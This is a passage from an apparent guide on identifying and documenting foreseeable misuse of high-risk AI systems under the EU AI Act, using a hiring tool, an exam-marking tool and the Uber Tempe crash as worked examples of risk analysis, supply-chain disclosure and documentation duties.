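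Outside testers have no product to launch and often know attacks that the provider's staff have never tried. But an analysis they led would probably lean towards tricks such as hidden instructions in CVs, and they rarely have time to learn how a customer's office works. They also depend on the provider for access and payment, which limits their independence.

### Should the builders review their own work?

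The usual argument for separate reviewers is that a product team doesn't want to discover a serious misuse shortly before a promised release. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Ethicists and social scientists outside the product teams often identified these risks, and they did not share the teams' incentive to launch. An ethics analyst said it can be hard to get product teams to reduce a risk "because they just want to launch the product".

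Much of the case against separation comes from the same interviews. Reviewers sometimes had no power to act on what they found, and where review was optional, only some teams used it. A product manager said that the right experts are usually not on the team, and that it takes time to find them and explain the project. Only two of the 30 interviewees were engineers, so the study mostly reflects the reviewers' view. Builders may also stop thinking about misuse once they know that somebody else will, much as some academics relied on their ethics boards.

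A reasonable compromise is to have builders and reviewers search for misuses together, but to keep the product team from deciding alone whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) discusses a more detailed split. The code concerns general-purpose AI models that pose systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models, so it doesn't apply to the hiring tool. Its four responsibilities could still be adapted to the company:

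| Responsibility | Rough meaning | At the hiring company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oversight | Supervise the whole process | The board |
| Ownership | Manage the risk from day to day | The head of product |
| Support and monitoring | Help the owner and check progress | A risk manager outside the product team |
| Assurance | Check independently that the process works | An internal auditor or outside reviewer |

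The code also requires that the people with these responsibilities get adequate staff, money, information and computing power. This would help with one of the problems described in the interviews, because a reviewer who can't see how long recruiters keep each application open is unlikely to discover that they aren't reading the applications. These resources alone would not give reviewers the power to stop a release.

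A company of eight people can't give the four responsibilities to four different employees. It could make the head of product responsible for the risk and pay an outsider to spend two days looking for flaws in the list. The founders, who may want to launch the tool more than anyone, would still decide whether to release it.

### Why one analyst is not enough

Even a well-chosen analyst will miss a lot. Usability researchers call the differences in what analysts find the evaluator effect. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John had four evaluators separately analyse the same four videotaped test sessions. Of the 93 problems they found in total, only 20% were found by all four evaluators, and 46% were found by only one. Because the evaluators watched the same tapes, these differences came from them and not from the users.

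*The evaluator effect*, a review of eleven studies covering three common usability methods, found that the effect occurs among experienced evaluators as well as novices, and for severe problems as well as cosmetic ones. MeasuringU's *The Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations* puts agreement between evaluators in this research at 5% to 65%. Adding a second analyst is therefore likely to help more than replacing the first with a better one.

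The formula for participants in a usability test also estimates how much extra analysts help. If *p* now stands for each analyst's chance of finding a given misuse, and *n* analysts work separately, the share of misuses that at least one of them finds is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

| Analysts | Share found if *p* = 0.31 | Share found if *p* = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 31% | 5% |
| 2 | 52% | 10% |
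| 3 | 67% | 14% |
| 5 | 84% | 23% |
| 10 | 98% | 40% |

The value 0.31 comes from usability research in the early 1990s and is the basis for the popular rule that five evaluators are enough. *Capturing Usability Problems for People Living With Dementia* cites earlier work with similar results, in which three to five experts found 74% to 87% of the problems. But those experts could see the screen they were evaluating, whereas an analyst has to imagine most misuses. If *p* is only 0.05, the hiring company would need about 36 analysts to find the same 84%.

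An average *p* can also be misleading, because the rule of five works worst for obscure misuses, which are the ones a company most needs help to find. Suppose half the possible misuses are fairly obvious, with a *p* of 0.57, and the other half are obscure, with a *p* of 0.05. The average is still 0.31, but five analysts would find 99% of the obvious misuses and 23% of the obscure ones, or about 61% overall instead of 84%.

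The formula assumes that analysts miss things independently of one another, which isn't true of five engineers who share an office. The second analyst should have a different background from the first, and the two should write their lists before they meet, because people tend to follow whoever speaks first.

Analysts from different backgrounds will also disagree about how serious a risk is. *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)* examined a radiation treatment and found that members of different professions, and staff at the two hospitals, ranked the same failures differently. The disagreements between hospitals often reflected how each one worked. If a former recruiter and an engineer give the automatic cut-off very different scores, the company should find out why before averaging the scores, since the recruiter may know of employers where the cut-off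 is a written rule.

### Estimating what nobody found

Two separate lists also give a rough idea of how many misuses are missing from both. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then see how many fish in a second catch have marks.

Suppose that one team at the hiring company finds 20 misuses and another finds 15, and that 10 are on both lists:

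1. The second team found 10 of the first team's 20 misuses, which is half.
2. If it found half of all misuses, and it found 15, the total is 30. In general, the estimate is the product of the two lists divided by the overlap: 20 × 15 / 10 = 30.
3. The two teams together found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different misuses.
4. About 5 therefore remain unfound.

Only about 17% of the failures identified by the two London hospital teams appeared on both lists. If the lists had been equally long, this overlap would suggest that the teams together had found only about half of all the failures.

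The estimate depends on what the company counts as the same misuse. One team might write "rejects everyone below 60" and the other "never opens the bottom half". If the company counts two more such pairs as matches, the overlap rises to 12 and the estimate falls to 25, with 2 misuses still unfound. If it accepts only 8 matches, the estimate rises to 37 or 38, with about 10 unfound.

A more serious problem is that teams tend to share blind spots, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose there are another 12 misuses that neither team would think of, perhaps because nobody on either team has worked with software agents. The lists would still contain 20 and 15 misuses, with 10 in common, so the estimate would still be 30. But the true total would be 42, and the teams would have missed 17 misuses instead of 5.

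The hospital teams had a blind spot of this kind. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared the two teams' lists with 22 incidents involving the same antibiotics. The teams had listed the types of failure behind 13 of them. Of the other nine, seven were omitted doses, the most common type, which neither team had included. Both teams were multidisciplinary, so mixing professions does not always prevent such gaps. The incidents came from the three years before the analysis and were in the hospitals' own database, so searching it would have revealed the gap.

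The estimate can also be too high. If one team consists of recruiters and the other of security testers, they will look for different things, and the small overlap between their findings will inflate the estimate. The company shouldn't rely much on the figure of 5 in either case.

A third analyst with a very different background, such as someone who advises rejected applicants, can check the estimate of 30 misuses. If the estimate is right, the combined list of 25 contains five sixths of all misuses, so if the third analyst finds 12, about 10 should already be on the list. If only 6 are, the same calculation gives a total of 25 × 12 / 6 = 50, and the company should keep looking.

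## What do engineers know about edge cases, and how does it reach the risk file?

An edge case is an unusual input or condition, often at the limit of what engineers built or tested a system for, where its behaviour may change. Misuse is something people do, and it is easy to confuse with an edge case because many misuses work by pushing a system into one.

Suppose the engineers behind the exam-marking tool know that it gives longer essays higher marks. With ordinary essays this does little harm, because pupils who know more tend to write more. The tool goes badly wrong only on long essays with little content, which few pupils hand in while a human examiner does the marking. Once pupils hear that longer essays get higher marks, they will start padding theirs, and long essays with little content will become common.

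The effect can be large. Say that 0.5% of the essays in the company's test data contain heavy padding, and that the tool gives 60% of those too high a mark. The share of all essays with an inflated mark is then

0.5% × 60% = 0.3%

A busy team might reasonably leave that for later. If one pupil in five starts padding, the share becomes 20% × 60% = 12%, even though the tool hasn't changed. (The figures are invented.) The engineers measured the 60% correctly, but the 0.5% describes how pupils wrote before they had a reason to pad.

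Edge cases can arise without misuse. A marking tool may give the wrong mark to a pupil with very unusual handwriting even when everyone uses it properly, and that risk belongs to the intended use. A head teacher who uses the marks to decide promotions is misusing the tool even if every mark is accurate.

### Where the knowledge sits

Engineers rarely keep what they know about failures in one place. The best starting point is probably error analysis, which means reading through a system's mistakes and sorting them by cause. Engineers would notice the padded essays there. Results for subgroups can reveal weaknesses that don't show in the average, for example on essays by pupils writing in a second language. Threshold tests show what happens when engineers move a cut-off, such as the confidence level below which the tool refuses to propose a mark. Bug reports often list the steps that reproduce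 a fault, and some of those steps are user actions.

Abandoned designs are a less obvious source of information about misuse. For example, a team may have built a "mark again" button and dropped it because the same script got a different mark each time. The company can infer from this that a teacher who keeps uploading a favourite pupil's script will eventually get a better mark.

An engineer interviewed for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) said their team had removed parts of its software that would have made it too easy to turn face detection, which finds a face in a picture, into facial recognition, which identifies the person. The engineer accepted that others could still train such a model themselves. This account already covers the misuse, how easy it would be, the control and the residual risk, so somebody would only have to copy it into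 the risk management file.

The rest of this knowledge is unwritten. For example, a support engineer may know that one school always photographs its scripts with a phone, but may never have had a reason to record it.

### Turning a known failure into a risk entry

Most of the methods for finding misuse start from what people might do, or from how parts of a system might fail. A company whose engineers already know some weaknesses can start from those and work back to the people:

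1. List the conditions under which the team knows that the system fails or becomes unreliable.
2. For each condition, ask which human actions would bring it about, and who might have a reason to take them.
3. Test the condition and the action together.
4. Record the result as a risk, or record why the team dismissed it.

Engineers can do step 1 almost alone, but step 2 needs someone who knows schools. For the exam tool, the outcome might look like this (the results are again invented):

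| Known failure | Source | Action that would trigger it | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long, empty essays get too many marks | Error analysis | Pupils pad their essays | Risk: padding gains 7 marks out of 100 |
| Marks are less accurate for second-language writers | Subgroup results | A school uses the tool for newly arrived pupils | Risk: needs its own test |
| Many wrong marks when the confidence threshold is low | Threshold tests | An administrator lowers it to save marking time | Risk: remove the setting |
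| The tool skips lines in dark images | Bug reports | A teacher photographs scripts in poor light | Risk: reject dark images |
| The tool crashes on scripts of more than 60 pages | Bug reports | None found | Dismissed: pupils can't write 60 pages in a two-hour exam |

Step 3 needs some care, because a longer essay may deserve a higher mark. The company could take 100 essays, add 300 words of repetition to each, and have both the tool and human examiners mark the two versions. If padding raises the tool's average mark by 6 points and lowers the examiners' by 1, the undeserved gain is

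6 − (−1) = 7 points

Without the examiners, the company would not know how much of the 6 points the pupils had earned.

The dismissal in the last row is more useful than "unlikely" because it includes the fact it depends on. If the sales team later offers the tool for coursework, where a 60-page script is quite possible, anyone who reads the entry can see that the reason no longer holds.

### The Uber test vehicle

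In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from any crossing. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the vehicle's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Its classification switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and after each switch it ignored her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. The software's design also did not account for jaywalking.

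The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it worried about false alarms, and it relied on the human operator to step in. The operator was streaming a video on a phone and had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down.

Uber had most of the information it needed to predict this. Its trainers used motorised dummies to prepare operators for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones. It seldom checked the videos from inside the vehicles, so the true number may have been much higher. Yet in the autumn of 2017 it reduced the crew from two people to one. It had no dedicated safety manager, and the head of operations was supposed to do that job as well, despite having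 no experience in safety management.

In the procedure above, this case would have been one row, with a pedestrian away from a crossing as the known failure and an operator looking at a phone as the action that makes it deadly. The operator's inattention removed the only protection against the software's failure, though it didn't cause that failure. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. It also found that Uber had not adequately managed the "anticipated safety risk" of the system's limits, or recognised the risk that operators would stop paying attention to a machine that usually worked.

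After the crash, Uber changed the software to account for jaywalking and to keep a record of where an object had been. It also brought back the second operator and installed cameras that sound an alert when the driver looks away. In Uber's simulation, the September 2018 software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact and avoided it. Although an accident is easier to prevent once it has happened, jaywalking and drivers' phone use were already familiar hazards, and a technical fix took about six months.

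The vehicle was a prototype and its operator worked for the developer, so this was not misuse by a customer. A company selling a system that needs constant supervision would have less control over the people supervising it.

### Why the knowledge gets lost

Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. The engineers generally acknowledged that AI could do harm, but usually thought someone else in the supply chain should deal with it. One compared the work to making a machine that makes pipes, one of which a customer then turns into a gun barrel. Another, who built translation demonstrations, left bias to whoever would build the final service, assuming that any engineer in the field would know about it.

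The exam company may buy its language model from one firm and its handwriting reader from another. If both suppliers assume the company already knows the weaknesses of their products, neither will tell the company about them.

Inside companies, too, the people who knew how the system failed and the people who knew how customers behaved did not seem to be working on the same document in two cases from the interviews. One user experience researcher, who talked to customers, saw some value in filling in the ethics assessment, but engineers often did this and "it was not my role". On another team, a contractor wrote the first model card. The interviews date from 2022 or earlier, and the engineers had no duty under the AI Act, so attitudes may have changed since.

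There is some evidence that practice has improved. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI systems. Studies from 2018 to 2022 often found no documentation of this kind of work. More recent ones describe specialist staff and internal databases of user-reported failures. But it is often unclear who is responsible for the documents, and models change faster than people can update the documents.

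Language is another obstacle. Deng and colleagues found that technical staff often lack training in explaining their results to compliance staff, who struggle to translate policies into instructions for engineers. An engineer might report that "score correlates with token count", and a risk manager might record this without realising that pupils can exploit it. Nearly all the evidence in the review is what people told researchers, since only two of the 161 studies ran controlled experiments.

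A company can also lose knowledge when someone leaves. In *Learning From Software Failures* (Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues, 2025), ten engineers at a national space research centre described how they learn from mistakes. None had a formal process for it, and half said that nobody wrote the lessons down. All of them relied on the same senior colleague, who remembered a project manager calling in distress because a satellite would not start. The colleague replied that the fault was a known one and had been fixed three months earlier. Another engineer, who joined just before a more experienced colleague left, said that "so much knowledge was just gone within seconds".

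This was a small study of general software, and two of the ten engineers also co-wrote it. Five interviews in other industries, including healthcare and car making, produced similar findings. If people who write software for spacecraft don't record their failures systematically, a start-up that sells exam software probably doesn't either.

### What one company must tell another

Article 25 of the AI Act covers some of the knowledge that gets lost between companies. It applies when one company becomes the provider of another's system, for example by changing the system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July 2026 amendment to the Act, the initial provider then stops being the provider of that system. Where relevant, it must still tell the new provider about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it technical access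 for testing.

A company that turns a chatbot into an exam marker becomes the new provider, and it needs both information about the model and access to test it. The chatbot company may know that its model favours long answers, but it has probably never tested the model on the work of bored sixteen-year-olds, so the new provider has to do that itself.

The word "known" is ambiguous because the article doesn't specify whose knowledge counts. If one engineer noticed the problem with long essays and told nobody, the chatbot company might argue that it did not know about it. If only written knowledge counted, companies would have a reason to write less down. A new provider can partly avoid this problem by asking the company specific questions, such as how the mark changes when an essay doubles in length, instead of asking for a list of known problems.

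The chatbot company can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that its system "is not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". The exam tool's maker probably couldn't use this exception to keep information from a reseller that puts its own name on the tool, because a system that was high-risk from the start can't be changed into a high-risk one.

Under a separate rule, the provider of a high-risk system and any supplier of its models, tools, services or other components must have a written agreement. It must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The rule doesn't mention failure modes, so the exam company should write them into the contract, along with results for subgroups and a duty to announce changes to the model. A small company may find it hard to get these terms from a large supplier.

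Suppliers that publish their components under a free and open-source licence don't need an agreement, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The exam company therefore can't demand anything from the volunteers who maintain its free PDF reader, and has to look for the software's weaknesses itself. Developers of free general-purpose models do need agreements, but they seem unlikely to sign one with every company that downloads their model.

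Even a good contract cannot transfer knowledge that nobody has. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why users may not learn about risks from the supply chain. Suppliers may withhold what they know, most likely for commercial reasons. They may not realise that they have created a risk. The risk may also come from how several components interact and appear only in use. Article 25 mainly helps with secrecy, though access for testing may reveal some of the other risks. Like the other high-risk duties, those in Article 25 start in December 2027 at the earliest.

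### What engineers don't know

People who build a system tend to use it correctly. The exam tool's engineers always upload the marking scheme before the scripts, so they may never have seen what happens when a teacher uploads the scripts first. Deng and colleagues report that companies now ask users to help with testing, partly because users find edge cases that internal teams overlook. This testing usually happens late in development, when the main features are final and design changes are expensive.

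Engineers may also know little about the place where people will use their system. Widder and Nafus interviewed a student who was building software to detect cancer in X-ray images. The student didn't know what an X-ray machine looked like, and so couldn't judge how differences in the machine's light might affect the data.

*From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (2025) describes a quick exercise in which audiences of mainly engineers, managers and researchers were given 47 ways AI systems can fail and ticked those they had already considered in their work. Most ticked fewer than 20, and very few ticked more than 30. They tended to recognise failures in the model and the application, and to overlook those in data pipelines or in coordination between AI agents. Some of the 47 were probably irrelevant to some people's jobs, so a low score doesn't prove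 carelessness. Still, misuse through "interaction with other systems" is likely to arise in the areas they overlooked.

Step 1 of the procedure is much less complete for large language models. Engineers who write a program with fifty rules can check what each rule does with an odd input. A language model accepts any text, and its makers have seen its response to only a tiny fraction of what pupils could write. The exam company knows even less if it rents the model from a supplier. An update can also remove old failures and add new ones, so the list of known failures should state which version of the model it describes, and the company should repeat the tests when the version changes.

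Engineers can also be wrong about what they think they know. Deng and colleagues cite an experiment in which data scientists trusted charts meant to explain a model without fully understanding them, and used them to explain away suspicious behaviour. A failure that the team thinks it has already explained may therefore deserve a second look.

### Writing down bad news

An engineer who writes "the tool rewards padding" makes work for colleagues, may delay a release, and creates a record that a court could later order the company to disclose. Investors can also discourage engineers from writing such things down. Widder and Nafus cite research on AI start-ups whose founders effectively had to hide their ethics work from venture capital funders, because the funders did not want admissions of limitations.

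A company can make it easier for engineers to report failures honestly by not requiring them to decide whether a failure is a risk, and by giving that decision to someone outside the product team. After the Tempe crash, Uber went further by letting any employee of its self-driving division report a safety concern and ask for testing to stop.

Engineers whose company refuses to record what they tell it may be able to report the refusal under Article 87 of the AI Act, which applies the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. The directive protects employees, contractors and former staff against retaliation such as dismissal or demotion, if they had reasonable grounds to believe their report was true. They can report within the company or go straight to an authority, but the directive protects people who go to the press only in narrower circumstances. If an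 employer punishes a whistleblower who then sues, the employer has to prove it had other reasons.

The directive protects people who report breaches of the law, but an exam tool that rewards padding doesn't break the Act merely by having that weakness. Leaving a known weakness out of the risk analysis could be a breach, but for the exam tool only from December 2027, when Article 9 starts to apply. The directive also covers potential breaches that are very likely to occur, but an engineer would find that likelihood hard to show while the company still has a year to correct its file. An engineer at an image generator is in a stronger position because the ban on non-consensual intimate images already applies. If the engineer knows that users can easily get round the filter and the company does nothing, there may be a breach to report.

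## What has to be written down, and for whom?

When an engineer reports that an exam-grading tool rewards padded essays, the provider has to record this in three documents, each for different readers. The risk management file is the provider's own working record of what could go wrong and what it did about it. The technical documentation is for authorities and notified bodies, the independent organisations that assess some products before sale. The instructions for use are for deployers, such as schools.

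The three documents need different text because their readers need different information. A teacher needs to know that padding raises marks but doesn't need the test logs. An authority needs the logs to check that claim. The company's own staff also need a record of the scenarios they rejected, because a redesign may make one of them possible.

### Where misuse appears in the law

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider to document its risk management system, including the misuse analysis. The Act doesn't prescribe a format, so a well-kept spreadsheet could be enough.

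According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, the provider must draw up the technical documentation before the system goes on sale and keep it up to date. It must show that the system meets the requirements for high-risk systems and give authorities and notified bodies the information they need to assess this. If the AI system is part of a product such as a medical device, one set of documents covers both the AI Act and the law governing that product.

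The minimum contents are listed in Annex IV. The word "misuse" does not appear in the European Commission's *Annex IV* text, but several of its points call for material about misuse:

| Point | Required content | Example for the exam tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1(b) | How the system interacts, or can be used to interact, with other software | School records software can import proposed marks overnight |
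| 1(h) | The instructions for use | The warning about unread marks |
| 2(e) | An assessment of the human oversight measures | Whether teachers catch badly wrong marks |
| 2(g) | Test procedures, logs, and dated and signed reports | The padding test |
| 3 | Foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of risk | High marks for long, empty essays |
| 5 | A detailed description of the risk management system | How the company looked for misuses, and what it found |

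Article 11 requires the documentation to show compliance with Article 9. A provider that wanted to disclose little might leave out misuse because point 3 covers risks "in view of the intended purpose", or describe its procedure without the results because point 5 requires a description of the system. Neither reading fits well with Article 11. A description of a procedure, for example, can't show that the remaining risk from unread marks is acceptable.

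The clearest rule covers the instructions for use. Point (b)(iii) of Article 13(3), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, requires them to include any "known or foreseeable circumstance" that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights during intended use or reasonably foreseeable misuse. Providers therefore don't have to include harmless misuses. Recital 72, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also recommends illustrative examples of "intended and precluded uses" where appropriate.

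The same article requires the instructions to be both concise and complete. These aims conflict once a provider has found sixty risky misuses. The provider can group them by what the deployer has to do. For example, a single instruction to read every script before opening the proposed mark covers teachers who are tired, hurried or too trusting of the tool.

### Ten years of records

Under Article 18, the provider must keep the technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 18* page, the same period applies to the quality management documentation, the EU declaration of conformity and any decisions by notified bodies.

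The list doesn't mention the risk management file separately, but much of the file should be covered because the technical documentation has to describe the risk management system and the quality management system has to include it. It is less certain that working notes and rejected scenarios are covered. A provider would be wise to keep them, since they may be its only evidence that it considered a misuse and had a reason to dismiss it.

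It is also unclear when the ten years begin for software that a company sells continuously. If the exam company sells its tool from 2028 to 2034 and counts from the first sale, it could delete the documents in 2038, four years after the last school bought the tool. Counting from the last sale, as the EU's medical device rules require, is safer here.

A provider should also keep old versions of its documentation. If a pupil challenged a mark from 2029, the company could not answer the complaint with only its 2031 documentation, which describes a tool that no longer rewards padding.

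### A weak entry and a strong one

The recruitment example showed how an entry for an automatic cut-off develops. The exam tool has a different kind of misuse, in which a teacher uploads a favourite pupil's script repeatedly and keeps the best mark. Two companies might record it as follows (all details are invented):

| Field | Weak entry | Strong entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scenario | User manipulates the tool | A teacher uploads one script five times and registers the highest mark |
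| User | Any | A teacher with an ordinary account |
| Source | None | Engineers dropped a "mark again" button because marks changed between runs |
| Reasoning | Unlikely | Foreseeable: favouritism is common, and five uploads take minutes |
| Estimate | Low | 4 of 2,000 teachers do this for two pupils each, so 8 attempts a year, of which about 6 succeed. Average gain: 3.5 marks out of 100 |
| Control | Forbidden in the manual | The tool recognises the text of a script it has already marked and returns the first mark |
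| Test evidence | None | 200 scripts photographed again and uploaded. The tool recognised 196. Signed report, version 2.4 |
| Residual risk | Acceptable | About 0.3 raised marks a year, against a limit of 1 |
| Owner and date | Product team | Head of product, 10 March 2027. Review when the handwriting reader changes |
| Rejected scenario | None | A teacher alters the model itself. Rejected because it runs on the company's servers. Reopen if schools can install it |

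The weak entry may well be right that the risk is low, but nobody can check it. A new employee couldn't tell from the entry whether the company had tested anything or what change would make "unlikely" false.

The strong entry's figures can be checked. If marks for the same script vary at random, each of the five runs is equally likely to give the highest mark. The first run is therefore the highest one time in five, and the teacher gains something in the other four:

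8 × 4/5 = 6.4 raised marks a year

The gain depends on how much the marks vary. For a normal distribution, the highest of five results is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If the standard deviation is 3 marks, the gain is 1.16 × 3 ≈ 3.5 marks.

With the control in place, the teacher gets a new mark only when the tool fails to recognise a script, which happened in 2% of the tests. Over four extra uploads, the chance of at least one new mark is 1 − 0.98<sup>4</sup>, or about 8%. About half of these new marks will be higher than the first:

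8 × 8% × 1/2 = 0.3 raised marks a year

Four failures in 200 is a small sample, but even if the true failure rate were 5%, roughly the highest that fits the test, the residual risk would be about 0.8 a year and still within the limit. The estimate of four teachers is a bigger problem because it didn't come from a test. If 20 teachers did this, the residual risk would be about 1.6 a year and over the limit. The company should therefore label the estimate as a guess and plan to check its upload records after release.

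The "owner" should be a person or role with the power to act, because a product team as a whole can't be held to account for a missed review. The date and source show what the company knew at the time and how it learned of the misuse.

### A shorter form for smaller companies

Article 11 lets small and medium-sized companies provide the elements of Annex IV "in a simplified manner". The July 2026 amendment extended this to small mid-caps, which are too large for the usual definition of a small or medium-sized company but have fewer than 750 employees. A company that chooses this option must use the Commission's form, which notified bodies must accept.

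In October 2026, the European Commission's Article 11 page had no finished version of the simplified form, only the statement that the Commission "shall establish" one. The article sets no deadline. A company may use the simplified route only with the official form, so a start-up preparing its technical documentation now has to work from the full Annex IV.

The form will probably save small companies less work on misuse than they hope. It simplifies how they present the Annex IV information, but they still have to carry out the Article 9 analysis and write complete instructions for use. The promise that notified bodies will accept the form makes little difference to the exam company, because providers check most Annex III systems, including exam tools, internally, without a notified body.

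### What the Spanish templates ask

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, helped produce the most detailed official templates considered here. *Practical guides for compliance with the Artificial Intelligence Act* lists 16 guides, with Excel checklists for 12 requirements. The guides came out of a sandbox, a programme in which companies try out the rules with help from authorities. They aren't binding, and those on risk management and documentation date from December 2025, before the amendment.

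AESIA's documentation guide (2025) fills the gap in Annex IV. It tells providers to include the risk analysis report, the controls they applied, and a summary of all the risks they identified to health, fundamental rights and non-discrimination. For each test, they should record the date, the versions of the data and the system, the results, and the signatures of those responsible.

AESIA also wants a short guide for the people who oversee the system, like the leaflet in a box of medicine. It should explain what the system can and can't do, and list its suitable uses and foreseeable unsuitable uses. Providers should add examples of when the system tends to fail, information on automation bias and an explanatory video. A teacher is more likely to read a leaflet than a manual, so this seems a good way to meet the duty to be concise.

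Misuse is much less prominent in the risk management guide, also from AESIA (2025). Under its method, the provider starts with the system's components, such as training data, and identifies threats to each one. It then records each component, threat and risk in a register, with scores for impact and probability. Incorrect or fraudulent use and excessive trust in the system appear near the end of an annex, under other potential sources of risk. A provider that follows the method literally could therefore record many threats to data and servers before considering how a user, such as a tired teacher, might misuse the system. However, the guide's list of components includes end users, so a provider can start with them and enter each misuse as a threat.

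In the guide, risk is impact (scored 1 to 5) multiplied by probability (scored 1 to 3). In AESIA's example, a leak of employees' personal data scores 4 × 3 = 12, and better access controls reduce this to 4, the highest score the fictional company accepts.

With that limit, a harm with an impact of 5 can never be acceptable, because even the lowest probability gives 5 × 1 = 5. A harm with an impact of 1 is always acceptable, because its score can't exceed 3. This may be sensible, but it gives a company a strong reason to score a critical harm as 4 instead of 5. AESIA also describes the evaluation as qualitative and subjective, so the register should include the reasons for each score.

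### What developers write in practice

No provider has to produce a file under the Act yet, so the evidence on quality comes from other kinds of documentation, of which model cards are the most studied. *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined cards from Hugging Face. Developers had filled in the training section in about 74% of them, but the limitations section in only about 17%.

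That study is now mainly a historical baseline, but the many copied risk sections in the larger 2025 collection of risks from model cards suggest that little had improved. Hugging Face's template has a field for out-of-scope use that covers misuse and malicious use, but evidently a heading in a template doesn't make people think about the question. Copying also makes simple counts misleading, because a card with a pasted warning counts as having a risk section.

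Model cards are mostly voluntary, and many describe hobby projects, so a regulated industry is a better comparison. In *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024), Fehr, Citro and colleagues scored the public documentation of 14 radiology AI products certified for sale in Europe. The documentation contained between 6% and 61% of the information they looked for, with a median of 29%. Limitations for deployment were among the main gaps, and there were few warnings about particular patient groups or medical settings.

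In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) found similar gaps in the United States. They examined public summaries for 691 devices and found that 95.5% lacked demographic information. A hospital that doesn't know which patients a device was tested on can hardly tell when it is using the device outside its limits.

Both medical studies examined public documents, and the manufacturers may have given regulators much more. The results are therefore better evidence about what users learn than about the quality of the confidential files. The studies also measured general transparency, so they don't show how often manufacturers state foreseeable misuses.

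Researchers have begun to build templates for the AI Act itself. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) sorts the Act's duties into eleven groups, with risk management and technical documentation kept separate. It matches the duties with checks, each labelled as either a control, which examines processes and safeguards, or a test, which examines how the system behaves. The distinction is useful for a misuse file because a signed entry shows that somebody considered repeated uploads, but only the test with 200 scripts shows whether the tool recognises them.

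The hiring toolkit by Punzi and colleagues turns Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into questions for the provider. However good the questions are, a company that builds on another firm's general-purpose model may be unable to get the technical information it needs to answer them. An honest provider would then mark some entries "unknown" and have to decide whether it could still call the risk acceptable. Punzi and colleagues leave empirical evaluation of the toolkit to future work, so it is too early to say whether such questions lead to better files.

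### Documentation duties elsewhere

ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from 2025, gives guidance on assessing an AI system's impact on people and society. It is more explicit about misuse than Annex IV, with separate headings for intended uses, for unintended uses, and for system failures and reasonably foreseeable misuse. A provider could use these headings in its own file, but the standard is voluntary and following it doesn't create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

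Colorado's 2024 AI law required developers, who are roughly equivalent to providers, to give deployers a general statement of the system's "reasonably foreseeable uses" and its "known harmful or inappropriate uses". They also had to explain how the system should and should not be used. The word "known" makes the duty to disclose misuse narrower than the EU's, because a developer that never looked for misuse would have little to report. The legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026, and its future remained in dispute, so the 2024 wording is more useful as a drafting example than as a guide to what Colorado requires now.

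Since January 2026, South Korea's AI Basic Act has required companies that offer "high-impact" AI to have plans for managing risks and protecting users, arrange human supervision, and keep documents showing what they did to make the system safe and reliable. Its list of duties has no separate item for foreseeable misuse. A Korean company could cover misuse in its risk management plan, but it would need more detailed records to sell the same system in the EU.

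### Do published misuse lists help abusers?

A provider might worry that its instructions will teach people how to misuse the system. The exam company has recorded in its file that photographing a script again sometimes produces a different mark. If it prints this in the manual, a few teachers may learn a trick they would never have discovered on their own.

Besides giving the instructions to customers, providers of most Annex III systems have to upload them to a public EU database, where anyone, including pupils, could read them. The upload requirement has exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and migration.

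The worry that a manual will teach people to misuse a system is a poor reason to omit common misuses. Teachers can work out for themselves that they could copy an AI system's marks without reading the scripts, but a head teacher who doesn't know about this risk can't arrange checks. Keeping a system's weaknesses secret also tends to fail once pupils can compare their marks and work out that longer essays do better.

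The worry is more reasonable for tricks that take skill or luck to find. For these, the company can warn the school about the risk without giving detailed steps. In the instructions, it might explain that repeated uploads can occasionally change a mark, and tell the school where to find a list of scripts uploaded more than once. It can keep the method and the failure rate in the technical documentation, which isn't public. The school then has enough information to catch the teacher, though the warning still reveals that repeated uploads are worth trying. If even a general warning would make a serious abuse easy, the product probably needs a better control before release.

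### Do long lists of forbidden uses shift the blame?

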